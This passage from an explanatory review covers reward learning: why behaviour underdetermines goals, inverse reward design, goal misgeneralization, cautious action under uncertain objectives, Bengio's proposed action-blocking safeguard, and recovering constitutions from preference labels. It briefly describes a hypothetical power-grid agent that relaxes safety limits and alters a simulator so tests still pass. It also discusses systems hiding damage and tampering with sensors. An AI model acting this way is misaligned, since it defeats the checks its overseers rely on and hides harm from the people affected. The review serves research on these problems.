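Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 values one option at 0.01 and another at 0. They choose the first 50.25% of the time. A person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, and an observer would need more than 100,000 choices to tell them apart with 95% confidence. Confusing them would do little harm, because neither has a strong preference. But the learner can't avoid such cases by ignoring reward functions with small values, because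 potential shaping can make the values arbitrarily large without strengthening the preference.

The theorems don't show how often such failures happen in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Skalse and Abate recommend caution, careful checks of any learned reward function, and combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence.

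### When nobody knows how rational the demonstrator is

So far, the learner has had a behavioural model, even if a wrong one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that has to infer this model as well as the reward function. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The learner is assumed to know π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

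Any reward function then fits any policy. For any R, we can choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Take an average chess player who tries to win but sometimes blunders. The sensible description of her is a reward function for winning and a planner with limited foresight. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit her moves equally well:

- *No goal.* Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner always produces these moves, whatever she wants.
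- *Perfect success.* Her reward function gives 1 for each move she would in fact make and 0 for any other. Her planner is greedy, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- *Perfect failure.* Her reward function gives −1 for each move she would make and 0 for any other. Her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A fourth pair negates both parts of the sensible one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) also fits. Under this pair she wants to lose, and is about as bad at losing as she is good at winning under the sensible pair.

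How a machine built to help her should act depends on which explanation it accepts. If she has no goal, anything it does is fine. If every move she makes is what she wants, it should leave her blunders alone. Under the perfect-failure pair, it should get her to make any moves except the ones she would choose, and under the reversed pair, it should help her lose.

Could the machine at least find a policy that is reasonably good whichever pair is true? Let Reg(π, R) be the regret of a policy π under R, which is how far its expected total falls short of the best possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which holds for every policy π that the machine might follow:

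max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

For any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Regret is how much less a policy earns than the best policy. Suppose that under a reward function R the best policy earns 10, the worst earns −10, and the machine's policy earns 4. Its regret is 6. Under the reversed reward function, −R, it earns −4 and the best policy earns 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 whatever the machine's policy earns, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, so the machine can't use that behaviour to rule out the one with the larger regret.

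### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

All learning from data faces a similar problem, because countless odd hypotheses fit any set of observations. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and argue in three steps:

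1. From any pair that fits, a short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. The sensible pair contains information that the policy does not, because it has to specify which decisions were mistakes and how bad they were. It is therefore probably more complex.

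Suppose a degenerate pair needs 100 more bits than the shortest program for the policy, and the sensible pair needs 10,000 more. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, the degenerate pair is 2^9,900 times as likely as the sensible one.

The third step is a conjecture, supported partly by psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human bias would have to include many such details. But the problem raised by the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture. The reversed pair differs from the sensible pair by two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple, and the machine can't use Occam's razor to decide whether to help the player win or lose.

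One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a suitably designed language, the shortest program for the sensible pair could be the single character "0". They restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a reward function or picking the highest-scoring action, have short programs. This restriction seems fair, because anyone designing a language to favour the sensible pair would already have to know what made it sensible, and would be building that assumption into the language.

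Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If we count running time as well as length, degenerate pairs still rank among the simplest. Penalising only complex reward functions favours the pair with no goal, and penalising only complex planners favours the two pairs whose planners simply pick the highest or lowest reward. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a pair that combines two of them, using one in half of the situations and the other in the rest, could still meet this requirement.

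### What has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that no observation of behaviour can supply them. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation. The table predicts the person perfectly, but to build a machine that does better than the person, we have to know which entries are mistakes. A more accurate model of behaviour only reproduces the mistakes more accurately, so we need a separate model of the mistakes, which more data about behaviour doesn't provide.

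Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody starts from complete ignorance about human planning, and they see many options to explore between assuming only simplicity and assuming that people are rational apart from random errors. Boltzmann rationality is a strong normative assumption, since it is enough to recover the ranking of policies. The open problem is to find weaker assumptions that are closer to the truth and still sufficient.

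Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting into their candidate models of how people plan, and inferred people's biases and preferences together. This method works only for biases that someone has thought to include.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and assumes a limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible total reward. A reward function remains a candidate only if every demonstrator stays within their limit under it. For example, if an expert is assumed to come within 1 point of the best total, any reward function under which the expert falls 3 points short is excluded. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidates. Such limits can't exclude a reward function that is zero everywhere, because nobody can fall short under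 it. Unless the learner also fixes the scale of the rewards, the limits can't exclude a reversed reward function with small enough values either.

We could also learn the planner from tasks whose goal we already know. If we offer the chess player a large prize for winning, we can assume that she wants to win, treat her blunders as mistakes, and use what they reveal about her planning to interpret her behaviour elsewhere. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps. The approach also relies on the normative assumptions that she wants the prize and that she plans the same way when nobody has set the goal.

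Observing how a person reaches a decision may reveal their goal when the decision alone does not. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting as if he had them. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win and believe from his betting that he will. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, yet both lead to the same action. If we could see that she had estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above 50%, we would conclude that she wanted the money. To see this, we would need to know which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour. Researchers who look for goals inside trained neural networks face a similar difficulty.

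People work out one another's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. People must therefore share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. This suggests that a machine with the same assumptions could also work out people's goals, though nobody has yet written those assumptions down.

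People also disagree about how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which of two choices between gambles was rational. Some participants in the second study changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Asking people to point out their own mistakes therefore doesn't easily solve the problem, because their answers can depend on who asks and how.

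## How should a system act when its stated objective is incomplete?

Behaviour alone is consistent with many reward functions, but engineers usually also write a reward function or a list of rules, which covers the situations they thought of. In other situations, a system can follow what they wrote literally, or it can treat it as evidence of what they wanted and allow for several possible meanings.

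### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes the second approach. In its example, an engineer builds a robot that has to travel to a target. She expects it to cross dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that makes it move quickly and prefer dirt to grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't cover. If the robot follows the function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

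Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, the one they had in mind. Let V(s, r) be the true reward r that the robot would earn on average in that environment if it pursued the stated reward s. The probability that a designer who wants r will write s is then

P(s | r, training environment) = e^(βV(s, r)) / Z(r)

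A higher β means a more skilful designer. Z(r) is the sum of e^(βV(s′, r)) over every reward function s′ that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, starting from a prior probability P(r):

P(r | s, training environment) ∝ P(r) × e^(βV(s, r)) / Z(r)

Without Z(r), a candidate that gave 1,000 points for any behaviour would look very likely, because V would be large whatever the designer wrote. Including Z(r) removes this advantage, because the candidate raises Z(r) by the same factor.

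Suppose the training map has a dirt path of 6 squares and a shortcut across 3 squares of grass. Alice writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt path. The only other reward function she considered would have sent it over the grass. With β = 1 and three equally likely candidates for what she really wants, the result is:

| What Alice wants | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Posterior probability |
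|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she wrote | −1 | −3 | 0 | 48.8% |
| The same, but lava is a disaster | −1 | −3 | −100 | 48.8% |
| Grass is as good as dirt | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2.4% |

Under the first candidate, the dirt path is worth −6 and the shortcut −9, so Alice would write the reward function she wrote with probability e^−6 / (e^−6 + e^−9), or about 95%. Under the third, the shortcut is worth −3 and the probability is about 5%. The second candidate gives the same 95% as the first because the training map has no lava. Her reward function is good evidence about grass but none about lava, so reading it leaves the robot's estimate of lava's value unchanged.

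Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chose the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. When it had a detector for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed on lava, which one of them read as the target. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified instead of the lava.

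In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still did well if the stated reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. It did worse if the stated reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and work out how uncertain that sum was. No human designers took part in any of these tests. The method needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants.

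Later work has mostly added evidence about the reward function. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments and combines them, so a terrain missing from one environment may appear in another. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian inference on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs to compute a posterior over the reward functions a language model may be pursuing. A wide posterior indicates that many reward functions fit the pairs.

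### When training never separates two goals

Reward shapes the behaviour of most trained agents directly, and they don't maintain a list of possible goals. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the agent may end up with either.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin had been at the end of every training level, so agents could earn the reward by learning to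 reach the end, which was apparently easier than learning to get the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The ordinary agent may have got it more often only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. But someone has to realise that the coin's position matters before they can vary it, just as someone had to think of the weather for the delivery robot.

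Sometimes the designer's intention is unclear even to a human observer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either colour or shape, so the choice came from the network and the way it learned.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, most of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. By giving each object a score for each agent, they could correctly predict which object the agent would pick more often in about 90% of new pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the gem experiment. Goals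 from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, swapping the stages could change which objects the agent ended up preferring. An agent with an incomplete objective can therefore make consistent choices that differ from the ones its designer would make.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way of training. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner of 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns at least 0.99 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse, which will earn nothing when the cheese is elsewhere.

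Their alternative is to let an adversary pick the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best policy. If the mouse always heads for the corner, the adversary always puts the cheese somewhere else, so training cannot settle on that behaviour. They prove that a policy within 0.02 of the optimum for this kind of training falls at most 0.02 short on any mixture of mazes the adversary could have chosen. In their experiments, existing approximations of the method misgeneralised less often than ordinary training, but still sometimes did. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes. This is true for the cheese but not for Alice's lava. Her reward function gives the wrong number for lava, so more training on it would only teach the robot to cross it.

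### Guess, play safe or ask

Suppose Alice's robot can now choose between a direct route, with 4 squares of dirt and 1 of lava, and a detour over 8 squares of dirt. It has ruled out the third candidate and, from general knowledge, estimates a 5% probability that lava is a disaster. It can also send Alice a question, but it loses 1 point for the delay.

| Response | If lava is harmless | If lava is a disaster | Average |
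|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest meaning: cross | −4 | −104 | −9 |
| Prepare for the worst: detour | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Ask, then choose | −5 | −9 | −5.2 |

Acting on the most likely meaning takes little computation and is usually right, but it is not guaranteed to be right outside the situations the designer considered. Maximising the average is better because it accounts for the size of the loss, and here it favours the detour over crossing. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it amounts to planning with a single averaged reward function. If the robot had put the risk at 3% instead of 5%, it would have preferred crossing, and nothing in Alice's reward function supports either figure.

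The more capable the agent, the more harm a wrong guess can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe an agent that runs a power grid's software and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, a plan that an incompetent agent could not have carried out.

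They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with one fixed objective about outcomes will do worse than an untrained agent unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount grows with the information needed to specify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is out of reach. For a coding agent, they suggest the amount could be terabytes multiplied by millions or billions.

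The argument is weakest in assuming that knowing how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that people value alike, and argue that the requirement stays enormous if all the outcomes in a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. Real preferences have much more structure. For example, anyone who knows that Alice wants to keep her robot can guess how she would feel about it entering lava, acid or deep water. Marklund and colleagues leave richer forms of generalisation to future work. They also prove that, with some objective containing very little information, a system can still do better than the untrained agent if it optimises the objective only gently and stays close to harmless default behaviour, but the proof doesn't establish how gently it must optimise.

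*Preparing for the worst* guarantees that, if the true reward is among the surviving candidates, the robot never does worse than the figure it planned for, which here is −8. The robot gives up 4 points every time the lava turns out to be harmless. It would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, because gold is also disastrous under one candidate. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) reports that this caution helped a simulated robot avoid dangerous terrain it had rarely or never met in training.

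Worst-case planning also depends on where each candidate objective's zero point is set. Suppose one candidate gives options X and Y scores of 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 5. The worst case is 4 for X and 0 for Y, so the robot picks X. Now add 20 to both of the first candidate's scores. X still scores 10 points higher than Y under that candidate, but the worst case is now 4 for X and 5 for Y, so the robot picks Y. Someone therefore has to choose a common zero point before comparing candidates. In Lavaland, using the average behaviour from training as the zero point worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

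*Asking* has the best average in the table. The detour would do better if getting a reply deducted more than 3.8 points, and asking is useless in an emergency or if Alice doesn't know the answer. The robot must also be uncertain about its objective to see a reason to ask, and an agent that has settled on "reach the end" is not.

Well-chosen questions reduce how much the designer has to answer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the designer compare reward functions that the system selects to be as informative as possible. This did substantially better in new environments than inference from a single stated reward. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) first help non-experts list what matters in a task, then ask them to compare possible runs. Their method keeps a version space of weights consistent with every answer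 and narrows it to a chosen precision. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and only slowly with the precision. Neither method can generate a question about lava unless the features include lava or something that reveals it.

### Blocking an action that might break a rule

A separate system can apply the same caution to an agent that nobody fully trusts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One of its jobs would be to check another system's actions before they take effect:

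1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, it blocks the action.

Suppose the rule is "never destroy customers' data", the threshold is 5%, and an agent wants to delete some old backups. On the likelier reading (97% probability), data counts as destroyed only if no copy is left, and the risk of that is 0.1%. On the other (3% probability), deleting any copy counts, and there is a 90% chance that the backups contain customers' data. Averaged over the two readings, the risk is 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 90%, or about 2.8%, so a system that used the average would allow the deletion. The Scientist AI would block it, because the probability of violating at least one reading is at least 90%.

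This depends on whether a reading with 3% probability counts as plausible. If the cut-off were 5%, only the first reading would count and the deletion would go ahead. The cut-off therefore matters as much as the threshold. A low cut-off includes more readings, and their risks add up. With 20 plausible readings and an independent 1% risk of violating each, the probability of violating at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, so the system would block an action that is 99% safe on every reading.

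Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, had already analysed a related rule, which uses the highest risk under any single plausible theory. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can go against that person, but the most worried member's estimate of the risk is never below the correct one.

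They rank the theories by posterior probability because some deserve more trust than others. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest risk estimate from any plausible theory never falls below the true risk, however long the system runs. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and we want 99% confidence, α must be below 1 in 100,000. With so low a threshold, even a very unlikely theory can block an action. If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, the guarantee does not hold.

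An experiment tested the safeguard in a game where an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and an explosion ended the game if the reward went too high. With a low α, the safeguard rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high α, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a safeguard that averaged the theories. The threshold for a single action also has to account for how many actions follow, because an agent that accepts a 10% risk 25 times in a row has a 93% chance of disaster.

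Keeping unlikely theories helps with tampering. "Harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" fit the data equally well, much as "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" did, until someone interferes with the sensors. A cautious safeguard that keeps both theories can block the first attempt to interfere, provided the "harm has occurred" theory counts tampering as harm.

Bengio and colleagues regard excessive caution as an open problem, along with the amount of computation required and the errors neural networks would make in approximating the calculations. In the 2025 proposal, the system can pass unclear cases to people or hand over to a simpler AI system with narrower limits. A fallback like this is essential because blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and a car on a motorway, for example, can't safely stop steering. The proposal also leaves open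 whether the check would work against a capable agent that hides its goals.

### How people fill the gaps in contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write a complete contract. People can't foresee everything, thinking through unlikely cases takes time and effort, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't check. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

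Some remedies from economics apply directly to learned systems. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that weakening the reward for an easily measured task can be better when another important task is hard to measure. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. Likewise, a self-driving car's strong reward for speed could outweigh a weak and unreliable reward for considerate driving.

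Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on obligations that aren't written in the contract. In their example, a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that her employer, a court and most other people would hold her responsible for breaking it. Lawyers call these obligations implied terms. A robot rewarded for each box has no implied terms, so it knocks the vase over.

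They argue that an artificial system would need two abilities to do what the worker does:

- *It must predict what a community would judge to be wrong in a particular situation.* A fixed list of norms won't do. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.
- *It must count that judgement as a cost.* The worker may lose money or her job, but she would also feel guilty. A machine needs some equivalent of guilt, such as a penalty for any action that it predicts people would condemn.

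If a system loses points only when someone punishes it, it has an incentive to hide any damage it causes. Basing the penalty on a prediction of what people would condemn if they knew about it removes that incentive, as long as the prediction is accurate.

The first ability also differs from learning one person's preferences. Alice might not mind if her robot blocked the pavement, but her neighbours would. Norms come from how a group behaves and what it enforces, so a system that learned only from Alice could miss them. Today's language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what people condemn and can easily predict the reaction to a broken vase, but they may not act on that prediction when a task rewards them for ignoring it.

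Shared norms don't settle every case, and communities disagree. When the worker can't tell what her contract implies, she or her employer can consult a lawyer or go to court, and the court's ruling binds them both. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need legal institutions of their own for this purpose.

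## Can written principles be recovered from preference labels?

Companies that train chatbots usually learn what people want by asking many of them which of two answers to the same request is better. Each choice is a preference label. A company typically uses these labels to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then trains the chatbot to score well on it. Nobody can read a reward model to find out what it rewards, so researchers have tried to recover a short list of written principles from the labels.

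### A choice without a reason

A label records a choice but not the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset that also includes annotators' written reasons. A user wrote the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologised for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asked for English. The other named the two words it didn't understand and asked for more context. The annotator slightly preferred the second answer, explaining that the first seemed snarky and dismissive. From the label alone, we might have guessed that the annotator likes detail, because the second answer is longer and more specific. "Prefer more detail" and "don't be dismissive" both fit this label, even though they disagree on many other pairs.

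A label also hides how strong the preference was, or whether there was one. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of values, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. These two answers made up 48% to 100% of replies, depending on the model. A forced choice would have recorded a preference every time. People may be more decisive than models, but a forced choice hides their indifference too.

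Preference labels can't reveal whether annotators care about a quality if the two answers never differ in it. If both answers are safe, for example, the choice between them doesn't show whether the annotator cares about safety. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons annotators gave in HelpSteer2 with survey answers from the PRISM dataset, in which people described how AI should behave in general. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 records and 10.7% of the survey answers. For fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%.

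### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and its judgements help to train a chatbot. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start with the labels and look for a constitution of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

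1. *Propose.* A language model looks at one pair of answers and its label, and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
2. *Cluster.* The algorithm converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles with similar numbers.
3. *Sample.* It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random, to remove near-duplicates.
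4. *Test.* For each remaining principle and each pair, a language model decides which answer the principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
5. *Filter.* The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong.

Suppose politeness is relevant to 40 of 100 pairs, and the more polite answer won 26 times and lost 14 times. The politeness principle then scores 26 − 14 = 12. A principle about hot sauce that is relevant to only 3 pairs is dropped, even if it is right about all of them, because it is unlikely to help with new pairs.

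Findeis and colleagues tested the final constitution by having a language model use it to label pairs that the algorithm had not seen. High accuracy on this test can be misleading, because a language model can often predict what people prefer without a constitution. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore repeated the test with every label reversed. GPT-4o then matched only 27% of the labels on its own, but 66% with a constitution learned from 65 reversed labels. The constitution must have added information that GPT-4o would not have used on its own. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

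The method can also point to possible biases. In AlpacaEval, when one answer was more clearly a numbered list than the other, the principle of choosing it matched about 73% of the labels. Findeis and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that annotators cared about lists, because several constitutions can explain the same labels equally well. Lists might be more common in answers that are better for other reasons.

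Real labels are much harder to explain than artificial ones. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) found that the original algorithm produced overly specific principles, such as engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked for more general principles and kept the most central one in each group instead of a random one. On artificial data created from five known principles, the original algorithm's constitution reproduced 92% of the labels and their improved versions 93% to 94%. On real data about harmlessness, all the versions scored about 61%. A constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 57%, so the recovered principles added only about 4 percentage points. They note that the answers in this dataset differ so subtly that people also struggle to guess which one the annotator chose.

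More evidence about annotators' reasons might help recover their principles. Bell and colleagues derive some principles from annotators' written reasons and others from the PRISM survey. Of 51 people who compared the resulting constitution with one from the original method, 41 preferred the new one for themselves. This doesn't show how much the written reasons helped, because the new constitution also included the survey's principles. All 70 comments from people who said they valued safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, which suggests that the survey made much of the difference. *Democratic ICAI* (2026) collects competing reasons from a debate between simulated personas. Annotators don't have to write reasons, but the simulated ones are only guesses at what they were thinking.

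### From a list of principles to a verdict

Even a list of the right principles may not determine which answer is better. Suppose a dog owner asks whether dogs can eat grapes. Answer A is a curt "no". Answer B is long and friendly, and wrongly states that a few grapes are fine. Three principles apply:

| Principle | Labels it got right in the past | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more accurate answer | 70% | A |
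| Prefer the more detailed answer | 62% | B |
| Prefer the friendlier answer | 58% | B |

A majority vote picks B by two to one, but a priority order, which follows the most reliable principle that applies, picks A. The priority order is clearly right here, since grapes can poison dogs. Now suppose the request is for a bedtime story about a whale. Story A is short and dull, while story B is rich and warm but calls the whale a fish. The votes are the same, yet most parents would choose B. A language model would probably get both cases right, but only by using knowledge of dogs and bedtime stories that isn't in the list of principles.

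*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. It divides the work into three roles: a discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor turns either these votes or the principles themselves into a verdict. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the constitution and judges the answers.

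They tested six language models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a collection of ordinary users' preferences. For each of the 18 combinations, they selected 30 principles and gave the same principles to five executors. Two of these used fixed rules, majority vote and priority order. Another two learned from the training labels how to combine the votes, one with a single decision tree and the other with many trees together. The table shows averages on held-out pairs, for principles from the original method and for principles that Clifford and colleagues had refined:

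| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on 266 of every 1,000 pairs, and each time exactly one of them matched the annotator's label. Their overall accuracies imply that the judge matched it in about 152 of these cases and the majority vote in about 114. The judge's unwritten way of weighing the principles was therefore only slightly better than counting votes.

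Verdicts based on the same 30 principles differed on more than a quarter of the pairs, depending on what applied the principles, so a list of principles alone is not a decision rule. An accuracy of 65% therefore measures a constitution together with the judge that applies it, and some of that accuracy may come from what the judge had already learned about people's preferences.

Learning how to combine the votes did not solve the problem. A decision tree checks one principle at a time, which suits a priority order but not a majority vote. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for odd d, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d principles exactly. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 end points, while a priority order needs only 59. Small trees therefore tend to behave like priority orders, and with refined principles the single tree agreed with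 the priority order on 95.5% of pairs.

In ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues' refinement, the discoverer tests each candidate principle on a small sample and drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a principle is only slightly better than chance, a language model rewrites it using examples of where it succeeded and failed. One original principle favoured answers with "more specific hashtags", while a refined one favoured correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". The "unless" clause settles some conflicts within the principle itself, which leaves less for the executor to decide.

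Principles that rarely apply can look much more accurate than they are. In one combination, half of the 30 original principles applied to at most two of the 520 training pairs (about 0.4%). The median accuracy was 100% on the training pairs but about 60% on new ones. Refinement reduced this problem. Even so, a principle's accuracy and how often it applies don't predict how much it will add to a list, because it may duplicate another principle.

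The votes also depend on which model is the annotator. When two models agreed that an original principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for refined principles. A model that repeated the task agreed with its own earlier votes only 80.5% of the time, so most of the disagreement between models could be due to inconsistency within each model. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowered the average. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other on the original principles 79.9% of the time, almost as often as a typical model agreed with itself. Stronger models might therefore interpret principles more consistently than the average suggests.

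Better agreement with the labels would still not identify the annotators' own principles, because quite different constitutions can fit the same labels, just as many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced constitutions with accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more.

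### Conflicts in a developer's own specification

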